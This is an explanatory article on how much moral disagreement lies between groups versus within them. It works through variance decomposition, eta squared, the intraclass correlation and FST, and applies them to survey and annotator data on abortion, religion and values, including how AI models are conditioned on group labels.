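# How Much Human Moral Disagreement Lies Between Groups Rather Than Within Them

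## What does it mean for disagreement to lie between groups or within them?

People can be grouped by nationality, religion, ethnicity, age, gender or political party. The between-group share of a moral disagreement is the fraction of the total variation in people's answers that is due to differences between group averages. The rest is within-group variation, the spread of answers among members of the same group. Psychologists and survey researchers use this division to judge how far the members of a country or religion share a moral outlook. Researchers who compare AI models with human opinion now face the same question.

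People disagree about abortion both between countries and within them. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports surveys of more than 30,000 people in 25 countries in early 2025. The share of adults who consider having an abortion morally unacceptable was 5% in Sweden, 47% in the United States, 51% in Turkey and 93% in Indonesia. Views differ widely between these countries, but Americans are also almost evenly split over whether abortion is morally unacceptable, since 31% think it is not a moral issue and 21% find it morally acceptable (Pew Research Center, 2026).

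Some of the American split follows party. In Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?*, 71% of Republicans and people who lean Republican call abortion wrong, against 24% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Opinion also varies within each party, since more than a quarter of the Republican group do not call abortion wrong and nearly a quarter of the Democratic group do. People of the same religion disagree too. Nearly all the Muslims Pew surveyed in Indonesia object to abortion, compared with about a third of those it surveyed in Israel.

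### Values, moral judgements and group labels

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines a value as an emotionally charged belief about a desirable goal that a person applies across many situations. Schwartz (2022) contrasts values with norms and attitudes, which usually concern one specific action or object. His theory has ten broad values, including power, security, tradition, benevolence and self-direction (independence of thought and action). Everyone ranks these values, and people everywhere experience conflicts between them, such as between tradition and self-direction. Two people who disagree in their values may therefore hold the same values but rank them differently.

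A moral judgement is narrower than a value. Malle and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, define it as an appraisal of an event, action or person in light of moral norms. The term covers quick evaluations of good and bad, judgements of what is allowed or wrong, and slower judgements of blame and character. "Abortion is wrong" is a moral judgement. Values influence such judgements but don't settle them, because people also have to decide whether a principle applies to a particular case. The share of disagreement that lies between groups may therefore differ for values and judgements, so each needs its own figure.

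A group label is any category a person is placed in, such as a country, religion, ethnicity, age band or gender. Each person has many labels, and the researcher chooses which one to divide by. This choice matters a great deal, as the American abortion figures below show.

### The three kinds of data

Value surveys ask large samples of people in many places the same questions. The World Values Survey has respondents rate abortion from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). Of the 1,900 people in the 2022 Dutch sample who gave a rating, 719 chose 10, 207 chose 5 and 96 chose 1 (World Values Survey, 2024), so even in a permissive country the answers cover the whole scale. The European Social Survey measures values more abstractly, by asking respondents how much they resemble the fictional people in 21 short descriptions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De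 Bie, 2026) used the survey's eleventh wave, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel.

In dilemma studies, participants decide what should be done in an invented case. In a sacrificial dilemma, as Malle and Robbins describe it, doing the best for the many would violate one person's rights. Researchers can change a single detail and see whether the choice changes. But details of the setting and action can determine which principle prevails, so a result for one dilemma may not carry over to another.

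The third source is collections of texts that many people rate, usually to train or test AI models. The raters are called annotators, and each text is an item. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three such collections, in which annotators mark texts as offensive or not. DICES averages 81 ratings per item, D3CODE about 33 and POPQUORN about 9. Offensiveness is only partly a moral matter, but these datasets record many people's judgments of the same text, along with their demographic details.

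Each rating of this kind comes from one annotator judging one item, so ratings vary with both. *Who and What?* (2026) adds that groups of annotators may differ only on certain texts, which is called a group-by-item interaction. Wang and colleagues discuss a post in D3CODE that most annotators found inoffensive but a Japanese annotator found offensive. They link this difference to the historical sensitivity of the post's topic. Averaging over thousands of unrelated posts can hide a difference like this.

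### Dividing the variation

Variance is the standard measure of how spread out a set of numbers is. To find it, take each answer's distance from the average, square the distances, and average the squares. If everyone gives the same answer, the variance is zero. When people fall into groups, the variance splits exactly into two parts:

**total variance = variance between group averages + average variance within groups**

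Larger groups count for more in both parts, in proportion to their size. The between-group share is the first part divided by the total.

Suppose eight people answer a question on a ten-point scale. Those in group A answer 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those in group B answer 2, 4, 6 and 8.

| | Answers | Average | Variance within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Group B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 5 |
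| Everyone | 2 to 9 | 5.5 | – |

Each group's average lies half a point from the overall average of 5.5, so the variance between groups is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. Inside each group, the answers lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 points from the group's average, so the variance within each group is the average of 9, 1, 1 and 9, or 5. The total variance is 5.25, and the between-group share is 0.25 divided by 5.25, or 4.8%. The other 95.2% is disagreement among people in the same group.

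The same arithmetic works for yes-or-no answers if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If a proportion *p* of people say yes, the variance is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is largest when opinion splits evenly. For the abortion figures from all 25 of Pew's countries, with each country counted equally, the variance between countries is 0.063 and the total is 0.241, so the between-country share is 26%. About three quarters of the variation is therefore among people who live in the same country, even though national figures run from 5% to 93%.

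The American figures show that the same answers can give very different between-group shares, depending on how people are grouped. If the two parties are treated as equal in size, party accounts for about 22% of the variation in whether Americans call abortion wrong. Gender accounts for about 0.5%, since 51% of men and 44% of women call it wrong. Moral disagreement has no single between-group share, because the share depends on the question, the grouping and the population.

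### Variance as disagreement between two people

Variance is closely tied to disagreement between people. If we draw two people at random and square the difference between their answers, the result is on average twice the variance. *Variance and the sum of squared pairwise differences* (2021) sets out the identity in full. The difference between two people's answers equals the difference between their distances from the average. Squaring it gives one squared distance for each person, plus a cross term that averages out to zero over all pairs. Each squared distance averages to the variance, so the two together average to twice the variance.

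In the eight-person example, the squared difference between two people from the same group averages 10, twice the within-group variance of 5. For two people from different groups, it averages 11, which is the sum of the two groups' variances (5 and 5) and the square of the one-point gap between the group averages. The expected squared disagreement is therefore a tenth larger for people from different groups than for people from the same group.

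These figures assume drawing with replacement, so the same person can be drawn twice and differ from themselves by zero. *On Bessel's Correction* (Reichel, 2025) calculates the average for pairs of distinct people instead. For the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the average is 20 for distinct pairs and 16 with replacement. In very small groups, the choice can reverse a comparison. Distinct pairs inside group A differ by 13.3 on average, more than the 11 for mixed pairs. With a thousand people in a group, the correction is about a tenth of a percent.

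For yes-or-no answers, the average squared difference is the chance that two people disagree. On whether abortion is wrong, two Americans from the same party disagree about 39% of the time, and a Republican and a Democrat about 61% of the time. Party matters a good deal on this question, but people in the same party still often disagree.

### Whether groups differ, by how much, and what a label predicts

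Writers on group differences often run together three questions that can have quite different answers.

The strength of the evidence that two groups differ at all depends heavily on the number of people in the sample. In the eight-person example, a gap of one point could easily be chance. With 4,000 people in each group and the same averages and spread, the gap would be twenty times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), too large to reasonably attribute to chance. The between-group share is 4.8% in both cases.

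A statistically significant difference between groups can still be small. Annotators who labelled posts about US elections for *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) differed by political affiliation in how often they marked a post as conspiracy content. The association was highly significant, meaning that one so strong would appear by chance less than once in a thousand times. But its strength was only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V). For a yes-or-no label, the square of V is the share of the variation that lies between groups, which here is about half a percent. The strongest association in the study, between ideology and the label "speculation", had a V of 0.27, which gives a between-group share of about 7%.

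How well a group label predicts one person's answer depends on both the gap between the group averages and the spread around them. In the eight-person example, guessing each person's answer from the overall average gives an average squared error of 5.25. Using the average of the person's group instead lowers the error to 5. This 4.8% reduction equals the between-group share, and it is the most useful way to interpret that share. The member of A has the higher answer in only 10 of the 16 possible pairings of one person from each group. If the variance inside each group were 0.25, the same one-point gap would give a between-group share of 50%.

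A group difference can matter even when it accounts for a small share of disagreement. Forecasting a referendum, for example, requires averages, and a few points can decide the result. But inferring an individual's view from the group average is a mistake, which social scientists call the ecological fallacy. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn against it because people who share an identity do not always rate texts alike. Geneticists had a similar argument earlier about the genes of human populations.

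### Why AI developers ask

Developers and researchers often adapt or test AI models by country or demographic group. Wightman and colleagues found that studies comparing the values of language models and people have mostly compared whole countries and neglected the differences inside them. A common method is to condition the model on a group by giving it a person's group label, so that its answer fits that group. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for instance, tested whether naming a country in the prompt moves four language models' answers closer to those that people there gave in the World Values Survey. The test used 101 questions and thirteen countries.

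How well such a prompt can work for an individual user depends on how much of the variance lies between groups and how much lies within them. On abortion, a model that gave the most common Indonesian view would match the view of 93% of Indonesian adults. If the model knew only that a user was American, any single answer on whether abortion is wrong would misrepresent about half of Americans.

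## How is the between-group share calculated?

The calculation that gave 4.8% for the eight-person example is called eta squared, and it is the simplest estimator of the between-group share. The other estimators correct its tendency to overestimate the share, or extend it to categorical answers and to texts that many people rate. All of them divide a between-group part by a total, but their results for the same answers can differ by a factor of two or more.

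### Eta squared

Kroes and Finley (2023) set out the steps in *Demystifying Omega Squared*. The total sum of squares adds up every answer's squared distance from the overall average. The between-group sum of squares multiplies each group average's squared distance from the overall average by the number of people in the group, then adds up the results.

**eta squared = between-group sum of squares / total sum of squares**

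In the eight-person example this is 2 divided by 42, the same 4.8% as before, because each sum is eight times the matching variance.

Eta squared gives the exact between-group share for the people who answered, but on average it overestimates the share in the population they came from. Even if two populations have the same average, samples from them will differ a little by chance. Eta squared includes these chance differences in the between-group share, as Kroes and Finley explain.

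The size of the error is easy to work out when the groups do not really differ. With *k* groups and *N* people in all, the expected value of eta squared is then

**(k − 1) / (N − 1)**

If the group label is unrelated to the answers, eta squared still averages (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) for *N* answers in *k* groups. Roughly, this is because *N* answers can vary around their average in *N* − 1 independent ways, of which *k* − 1 are differences between groups, and each way gets the same amount of variation on average. Soch (2025) proves the result for R squared, the share of variance that a regression explains, in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*. The proof applies here because eta squared is the R squared of a regression whose only predictor is the group label.

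If the groups don't differ, the expected between-group share for 50 groups of 10 people is 49/499, or 9.8%. A researcher could therefore report that country explains a tenth of the variation when it explains none. *Variance of the coefficient of determination under the null hypothesis* (Soch, 2025) gives a formula for the standard deviation, which is about 1.9 percentage points here, so a result of 12% would not be unusual. With 1,000 people per group, the expected share drops to 0.1%. This bias is therefore small in large international surveys, such as the European Social Survey's eleventh wave, where it is 0.06%. In the eight-person example, chance alone would give 14% on average, about three times the 4.8% found.

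### Corrections for small groups

The usual corrections estimate how much of the between-group sum of squares is accidental and subtract it. They start from the within-group mean square, which is the within-group sum of squares divided by *N* − *k*. One such correction is epsilon squared:

**epsilon squared = (between-group sum of squares − (k − 1) × within-group mean square) / total sum of squares**

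Omega squared has the same numerator as epsilon squared but adds one within-group mean square to the denominator. The two are nearly equal except in very small samples. If 50 groups of 10 people gave an eta squared of 15%, both corrected figures would be about 5.7%.

A corrected estimate can be negative, although a true share cannot. Epsilon squared for the eight-person example is −11%, because the two averages are closer together than chance would usually make them. Researchers often report such a result as zero. In *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, Okada (2016) simulated this practice with four groups. When the true share was 1% and the sample had 20 people in all, 55% of the corrected estimates were negative, and setting these to zero raised the average omega squared to 5.7%. Okada recommends reporting the negative number, because zeros would inflate any later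 average across studies.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is based on a model in which each answer is the sum of an overall average, a deviation shared by everyone in the group, and a deviation specific to the individual. The variance of the shared deviations is the between-group variance, and the variance of the individual deviations is the within-group variance.

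**ICC = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)**

The result is also the correlation between the answers of two people drawn from the same group, which explains the name. To estimate it by analysis of variance, researchers use the within-group mean square (MSW) and the between-group mean square (MSB), which is the between-group sum of squares divided by *k* − 1. With *n* people in each group, the formula is

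**ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (n − 1) × MSW)**

When group sizes differ, *n* in the formula becomes a number slightly below the average group size. For the 50 groups of 10 with an eta squared of 15%, the ICC is 5.8%, close to the other corrected figures.

The ICC is also biased. In *A comparison of two indices for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, Shieh (2012) simulated groups with no real difference between them and set negative ICCs to zero. The average ICC was 6.4% for four groups of five people and 0.4% for ten groups of 50. When the true value was 30%, four groups of 50 gave about 26% on average, so a small number of groups can also pull the estimate down. Shieh also tested a corrected eta squared, which subtracts 1/*n* from eta squared and divides the result by 1 − 1/*n*. This corrected version did better than the ICC when the true share was small and worse when the share was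 medium or large.

The ICC suits groups that represent a larger set, as 30 countries may represent countries in general. It is much less suited to comparing men and women, or two parties. In the earlier example with 4,000 people in each of two groups, eta squared is 4.8%, but the ICC is 9.1%. The ICC is higher because it treats the two averages as a sample from many possible groups. It estimates the variance among those groups as 0.5, twice the variance of 0.25 between the two averages. Sampling error adds almost nothing to the gap. With 30 groups, the same adjustment raises the variance estimate by only about 3%.

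Most researchers now estimate the ICC with a multilevel model, which estimates the between-group and within-group variances together and can handle groups of different sizes. *Partitioning variation in multilevel models* (Goldstein, Browne and Rasbash, 2002) gives an example with 4,059 children in 65 London schools. After adjusting for an earlier reading test, the variance in exam scores was 0.092 between schools and 0.563 within them. The between-school share was 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 19%. This share covers only the variation not explained by the reading test, and both variances would have been different without that adjustment. Similarly, a between-country share adjusted for age or education covers only the variation those factors don't explain.

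Goldstein and colleagues then let the effect of reading scores vary from school to school. The between-school share now depended on a child's reading score, and it was markedly higher among children with above-average scores. Likewise, if age affects moral views more in some countries than in others, the between-country share will depend on the age at which researchers calculate it.

Multilevel models can also have more than two levels. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) has 4,309 annotators living in 21 countries, which are grouped into eight cultural regions. A model of their ratings could estimate separate variances for regions, countries within a region and people within a country. The share for country is then calculated from either the country variance alone or the sum of the country and region variances, and the two results can differ greatly.

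### FST for answers in categories

Some survey answers have no order, so they cannot be meaningfully averaged. For example, respondents may say that abortion is wrong, that it is acceptable or that it is not a moral issue. The fixation index (FST) instead uses the chance that two people chosen at random give different answers. That chance equals one minus the sum of the squared proportions of people giving each answer.

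**FST = (chance of disagreement in the whole population − average chance within groups) / chance in the whole population**

Suppose the three answers have shares of 60%, 20% and 20% in one country and 20%, 60% and 20% in another of the same size. Two people from the same country disagree 56% of the time. The combined shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, so two people drawn from the whole population disagree 64% of the time. FST is the difference of 8 percentage points divided by 64, or 12.5%.

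The between-group share is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. Geneticists introduced this index to measure how populations differ, and some researchers now use it to measure cultural distance. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, liken it to R squared and the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). They say that no mathematical rule makes a value of 0.01 or 0.1 "large" or "small".

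Beheim and Bell also point out that FST cannot reach high values when there are only two groups and an answer is very rare or very common. If 10% of people across two equal groups give an answer, the groups differ most when 20% of one group and nobody in the other gives it, and FST is then only 11%. If half of all people give the answer, FST can reach 100%. They therefore recommend reporting how common each behaviour is alongside any collection of FST values.

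### Yes-or-no answers

For a yes-or-no question, FST reduces to a simple formula, where *p* is the overall proportion who say yes:

**between-group share = variance of the group proportions / (p × (1 − p))**

This is the calculation that gave 26% for country and abortion in Pew's 25 countries, and eta squared gives the same result.

Many studies instead fit a logistic multilevel model, which assumes that a continuous leaning lies behind each answer and that a person says yes when the leaning passes a threshold. They report the between-group share on the scale of that leaning, called the latent scale. The model measures differences between groups in log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a yes. Answers show only which side of the threshold people are on, so the model can't estimate the variance of the leaning within groups and uses the variance of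 the standard logistic distribution, π²/3, or about 3.29.

**latent share = variance between groups in log-odds / (variance between groups in log-odds + π²/3)**

The two formulas give different numbers because the same difference in log-odds corresponds to a large difference in proportions near an even split and a very small one near 0% or 100%. In both rows of this invented example, two groups of equal size differ by 1 in log-odds.

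| | Yes in group A | Yes in group B | Direct share | Latent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion near an even split | 62.2% | 37.8% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| A rare answer | 8.0% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Goldstein and colleagues found the same pattern in real data from 800 respondents to a survey on the 1983 British general election. When they analysed preference for the Conservatives, three methods that use the scale of actual answers gave shares between 3.4% and 3.6%, while the latent formula gave 4.1%. For respondents with strongly left-wing attitudes, the model predicted that only 7.6% would vote Conservative, and the two more accurate direct methods gave a share of about 1%.

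The right scale depends on the application, according to the University of Bristol's *Partitioning variation across levels*. It describes the latent scale as reasonable for a pass or fail that comes from a continuous mark, but favors the scale of actual answers for voting. Moral questions can be of either kind. Answers to "Is this wrong?" may well reflect a continuum of disapproval, in which case the latent share describes how far groups differ in that disapproval. We need the direct share to know how well a group label predicts a person's answer. Averaging direct and latent figures from different studies makes little sense.

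### Several labels at once

Researchers who know each person's age, gender, religion and ethnicity can put all these characteristics into one regression. The marginal R squared is the share of the total variance that the characteristics explain together. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used it for ten datasets of rated texts. Their model predicts each rating from the annotator's characteristics and gives each text its own starting level.

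**marginal R squared = variance explained by the labels / (variance explained by the labels + variance between texts + residual variance)**

The conditional R squared adds the variance between texts to the numerator, so subtracting the marginal R squared from it gives the texts' share of the variance. In one dataset of toxic-language ratings, the marginal R squared was 4.5% and the conditional R squared was 61.1%. Differences between texts therefore accounted for 56.6% of the variance, and 38.9% remained unexplained.

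The shares explained by separate labels usually don't add up to the marginal R squared, because the labels overlap. *partR2*, a paper on software for dividing R squared among predictors, notes that correlated predictors often explain a lot individually but little once the others are in the model. Suppose country explains 12% of the variation in a moral judgement when used by itself, religion explains 10% by itself, and the two together explain 14%. Country then adds only 4 percentage points to what religion explains, and religion adds only 2 to what country explains. The other 8 points are shared between them, and no formula can show which of the two is responsible.

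A regression that adds up the separate effects of each label, as Hu and Collier's does, also misses effects that depend on a combination of labels. *Who and What?* found one in a dataset of hate speech ratings. Older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among the more conservative annotators, but higher ratings among liberals. Adding every combination of labels to the model would capture such patterns, but it would also create many small groups, which inflate the result by chance, as they do with eta squared.

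### Rated texts and the group-by-item interaction

In a dataset of rated texts, each annotator rates many items and several annotators rate each item. Statisticians call such a design crossed. A model for it needs a term for each source of variation:

**rating = overall average + item + group + person + group-by-item + residual**

- The item term is how much higher or lower everyone rates this text than the average text.
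- The group term is how much higher or lower the group rates texts in general.
- The person term is how far one annotator's general level lies from that of their group.
- The group-by-item term is the group's extra reaction to this particular text.
- The residual is whatever remains, including the person's own reaction to the text and random error.

Each of the five terms has its own variance, and in a balanced dataset these variances add up to the total variance. Separating random error from a person's own reaction would require some people to rate the same text twice.

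Leaving a term out of the model can distort the estimates for the others. Without a person term, 40 ratings by one strict annotator count as 40 independent pieces of evidence about that annotator's group. When *Who and What?* included a person term for the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN, no annotator characteristic had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis without that term had found such effects. The paper suggests the missing term may explain the difference.

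Leaving out the group-by-item term can hide disagreement completely. In this invented example, two groups of two annotators rate four texts for offensiveness from 1 to 5, and the groups have no other members. Texts 1 and 3 mock a religion, and texts 2 and 4 mock a national leader.

| Text | Ratings in group A | Average of A | Ratings in group B | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3 | 4 | 3, 1 | 2 |
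| 2 | 1, 3 | 2 | 5, 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 4 | 1, 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3, 1 | 2 | 3, 5 | 4 |
| All texts | | 3 | | 3 |

The groups disagree by two points on every text, but both average 3 across the texts, so a model that contains only group averages gives a between-group share of zero. The total variance of the 16 ratings is 2, and the group-by-item interaction accounts for 1 of it. Half of the variation therefore lies between groups when each text is considered separately.

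Real interactions are hard to estimate because few members of each group rate any one text. In D3CODE, at least three annotators from each of the eight regions rated every text. With exactly three from each, eta squared for a single text would average 7/23, or 30%, even if region made no difference. Researchers therefore have to estimate the interaction variance from many texts together, or test whether groups react differently to texts of a certain kind. *Who and What?* took the second approach, testing interactions between annotators' characteristics and features of the text, such as the number of hateful words. In POPQUORN, the presence of hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

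### The choice of denominator

The crossed model can give several between-group shares for the same data. Suppose the variances are 50 for items, 2 for groups, 18 for people within groups, 5 for the group-by-item interaction and 25 for the residual.

| Denominator | Groups' general levels only | With the group-by-item interaction |
|---|---|---|
| All variance (100) | 2% | 7% |
| Variance within an item (50) | 4% | 14% |
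| Stable differences between people's general levels (20) | 10% | – |

All five percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The total variance includes differences between texts, and most of those are not disagreement, since everyone may agree that a death threat is worse than a mild insult. Dividing by total variance will therefore give a low between-group share for any dataset that mixes very mild and very harsh texts. To measure how much of people's disagreement lies between groups, it is better to divide by the variance within an item. In the toxic-language dataset with a marginal R squared of 4.5%, leaving out the variance between texts raises the labels' share to 10.4%.

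Dividing the between-group variance by only the stable differences between people leaves out random error and reactions to single texts. The result is the share of stable differences in strictness that lies between groups, which is useful for comparing outlooks but of little use for interpreting any one rating. Averaging has a similar effect. If every annotator rated the same 40 texts and we compared only their average ratings, the residual variance would shrink from 25 to about 0.6, and the between-group share would be about 10%. Value surveys often average several questions into one score, so their shares tend to be higher than those for single questions, even when the groups differ no more.

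### How finely the groups are drawn

Splitting groups into smaller ones never lowers eta squared and nearly always raises it. In the eight-person example, suppose the two people with lower answers in each group live in cities and the two with higher answers live in villages. Splitting each group by place of residence gives four groups, with averages of 4, 8, 3 and 7. The between-group share rises from 4.8% to 81%, though nobody's answer has changed. If each person formed a group of one, it would be 100%. Corrections for small groups remove only the part of the rise that is due to chance.

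The share also depends on the relative size of the groups. If one of the two groups in the eight-person example made up only 5% of the population, the same one-point difference would give a share of 0.9%. Some researchers recruit equal numbers from every group, as Davani and colleagues roughly did with just over 500 annotators from each region. This design is sensible for comparing regions, but it gives the share for a hypothetical population with equal-sized groups, which should not be read as the share of disagreement among the world's people.

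### What a reported figure must state

To be comparable with another, a between-group share needs the following information:

- the estimator and any correction for small groups, with the number of groups, the number of people and a margin of error
- the question or items, the answer scale and, for yes-or-no answers, the overall proportion and whether the share is direct or latent
- the labels, how finely they divide people, and how much weight each group has
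- any other variables in the model, such as age or education
- the denominator, and whether the researchers averaged answers over items first
- for rated texts, whether the numerator includes the group-by-item interaction

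## How much of the variation in values lies between countries, and on which questions?

Country accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in people's general value priorities, and for a quarter to a third of the variation in their views on religion and sexuality. Even on the questions that divide countries most, more than half of the variation is among people in the same country. Published figures for country's share range from about 2% to almost 40%, mainly because researchers asked different people different questions.

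### General value priorities

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how far people in different countries agree on which values matter most. They analysed three sets of data, each of which measures values in a different way:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries
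- the World Values Survey, with representative samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries

They found more agreement than disagreement across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere largely agreed that values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence were highly important. If a national culture is a set of shared meanings, people should agree with their compatriots and differ from people elsewhere. Only the conformity values seemed likely to fit this pattern.

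People in different countries also rank values in much the same order, on average. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) found that benevolence, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) consistently ranked highest. Power, tradition and stimulation ranked lowest, with security, conformity, achievement and hedonism in between. The pattern appeared in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, and among schoolteachers in 56 nations and college students in 54. In 83% of the samples, the order of values correlated at least 0.80 with the common order.

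These correlations compare averages, so they don't show how much individuals disagree. A small country share doesn't show this either, because it is a ratio. If one value has a variance of 0.1 between countries and 0.9 within them, and another has 1 between and 9 within, the country share is 10% for both, but the second value has ten times the total variance. Fischer and Schwartz's results for autonomy, relatedness and competence are closer to the first case. *Burnout among psychotherapists*, a survey in 12 European countries, interprets their study differently, describing consensus within countries as very low. It reports a similar pattern in its own data and infers that people differ in their values wherever they come from. The two descriptions are compatible if they apply to different values.

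In *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) asked one question for each of Schwartz's ten values. Country accounted for 8% of the variance on average.

Differences in what people mean by abstract values don't seem to hide a large share of variation between countries. Two people who both rate security highly might be thinking of different things, such as a locked door and a strong army. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* compared such meanings by asking people in several countries for typical examples of values. Some examples depended on local circumstances, but in most cases examples varied more within countries than between them. In a second study, participants could reliably match most examples from another country to the values they were meant to illustrate.

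### Which areas of life differ most between countries

In *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025) calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) for 243 variables from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, using a dataset of 87,882 people in 59 countries. They also used a larger dataset that adds the European Values Study, for a total of 147,260 people in 88 countries. The larger dataset has only 139 variables and over-represents Western countries, so their main results come from the smaller one.

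To compare areas of life, they averaged the country shares of questions on the same subject. They grouped the questions in two ways, first by the survey's own sections and then by the judgments of 20 graduates from four English-speaking countries. They placed a question in one of the judges' seven domains only if at least 60% of the judges agreed. The table gives the results for six of these domains. Its last column, calculated from the country shares, shows how much more two people from different countries disagree than two people from the same country, measured by the average squared difference between their answers.

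| Domain | Country share | Extra squared disagreement between people from different countries |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 45% |
| Religion | 26% | 35% |
| Migration | 17% | 20% |
| Corruption | 17% | 20% |
| Economic values | 13% | 15% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 10% |

The results from the survey's own sections were similar. Differences between countries accounted for more than 15% of the variation in social capital, religious values and beliefs about other groups, and for 11% of the variation in trust. They accounted for less than 10% in economic values, views on science and technology, membership of organisations and the qualities that people want in children. The importance of religion in a person's life depended heavily on country, while the importance of family hardly did. No variable had more than 50% of its variation between countries.

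Palikot and colleagues call a between-country share above 15% high and one between 5% and 10% small. They also use within-and-between analysis, which divides the spread of group averages by the spread within groups. Researchers conventionally call a variable mainly individual if the result is below 0.58 and mainly a matter of country if it is above 1.73. When squared, these limits correspond to between-group shares of 25% and 75%. By that standard, country and individual differences both matter for sexuality and religion, and the other four domains in the table are mainly individual.

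The ranking of the questions by share barely depended on how finely the researchers divided people into groups. They repeated the ICC analysis with seven cultural zones, 791 regions within countries, and 3,524 towns and villages, and the results from the different levels correlated above 0.92. The shares themselves can still differ between levels, since smaller groups usually give larger shares.

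The choice of countries mattered much more. The country shares in the two datasets correlated at only 0.60, so the shares in one predict about a third (0.36) of the variation in the other. Palikot and colleagues nevertheless describe this overlap as strong. Adding many European countries evidently raises the country share for some questions and lowers it for others. The ranking of domains therefore applies to these 59 countries and could change with another selection.

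The domain averages also hide differences between questions, and a few unusual questions distort the averages for migration and corruption. The share for economic values is 13% when questions are grouped into domains by the judges' sorting but below 10% with the survey's own, so a difference of a few percentage points between two domains means little. The gap between sexuality at 31% and science at 9% is much too large to explain in this way.

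### Religion, nation and family

In 2012, Saucier and colleagues put a broader set of questions to 8,883 people in 33 countries that together held about two thirds of the world's population. Nearly all were college students recruited by local teachers with flyers and paid about $20. The questionnaire had 281 items from 17 sources, including scales for values, religion, nationalism, morality and personality. The main analysis covered 30 countries and used eta squared to measure the share of variation between countries. With more than 7,000 answers to each question, chance differences between countries add only about 0.4 percentage points to that share.

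The table shows the average country share for some of the sources. The last column gives the share after the researchers standardised each person's answers, which removes individual habits in using the scale, such as agreeing with everything.

| Subject of the questions | Number of questions | Country share | Share with standardised answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious practice and commitment | 5 | 34% | 26% |
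| Ethnic nationalism | 4 | 23% | 18% |
| Common customs, such as drinking and sleeping arrangements | 6 | 22% | 18% |
| Family values | 8 | 16% | 15% |
| Moral foundations | 22 | 12% | 11% |
| Machiavellianism | 5 | 12% | 10% |
| Schwartz's ten values | 10 | 8% | 7% |
| Personality | 40 | 7% | 7% |
| Amoralism | 14 | 7% | 6% |
| All questions | 281 | 12% | 10% |

The two highest shares, both 39%, were for how often people pray, meditate or study scripture in private and how often they attend religious meetings. Saucier and colleagues point out that people in the same country also differ widely in religiousness, but the differences between countries are so large that the share is still high. Religiousness is also an exception among values. Palikot and colleagues report that in Fischer and Schwartz's data the country share was about 25% for being devout, far above the 8% that Saucier and colleagues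 found for values in general.

The 22 questions on moral foundations measure which considerations people use to judge right and wrong, such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Country accounted for an average of 12% of the variance in answers to these questions, but the share varied widely. It was 27% for whether men and women have different roles to play in society, 26% for whether love of country makes an action right, and 24% for whether all children need to learn respect for authority. None of the questions about harm or fairness was among the 42 with the largest country differences.

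One of those 42 questions asks whether being good at math bears on right and wrong. Country accounted for 18% of the variance in the answers, or 14% after standardisation. Countries are unlikely to have a real moral disagreement about this, so the variation more likely reflects differences in how people understood the question or used the scale. Those differences may also raise country's share of the variance on other questions.

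How much countries differ in their views on the family depends on whether the question is about the family's importance or about roles within it. Palikot and colleagues found that people almost everywhere consider family important and that views on gender issues are relatively similar across countries. But in Saucier and colleagues' data, country accounted for 22% of the variance in agreement that the father should be the head of the family. The average for the four questions about traditional gender roles in the family was 20%, or 14% after standardisation.

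### Homosexuality, abortion and dishonesty

The World Values Survey and the European Values Study use the ten-point scale from the abortion question for many disputed actions, including homosexuality (Our World in Data, *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified*, 2025). CEQUAR's *Moral Dillemas of Poles* (2025) used 13 of these questions. Some are about dishonesty, such as claiming benefits one isn't entitled to, avoiding a fare, cheating on taxes and accepting a bribe. Others are about sex, family, and life and death, including homosexuality, prostitution, divorce, abortion and euthanasia.

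National rates of acceptance of homosexuality span most of the possible range. Euronews (2023) reported from World Values Survey results that 87% of respondents in Iceland accepted homosexuality, compared with about 9% in Russia and 7% in Romania. In the calculation from Pew's 25 countries, differences between countries accounted for 26% of the variation in views on abortion. That is fairly close to the 31% for the whole domain of sexuality, although Pew used answer categories instead of a ten-point scale.

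The country share for dishonesty is probably lower. The closest figures from Saucier and colleagues are 7% for amoralism (disregard for moral restraint) and 12% for Machiavellianism (willingness to manipulate others for gain). Country accounted for 19% of the variance in agreement that it is always smart to be completely truthful, but that question is about whether honesty is to one's advantage, and a person can doubt this while believing that lying is wrong.

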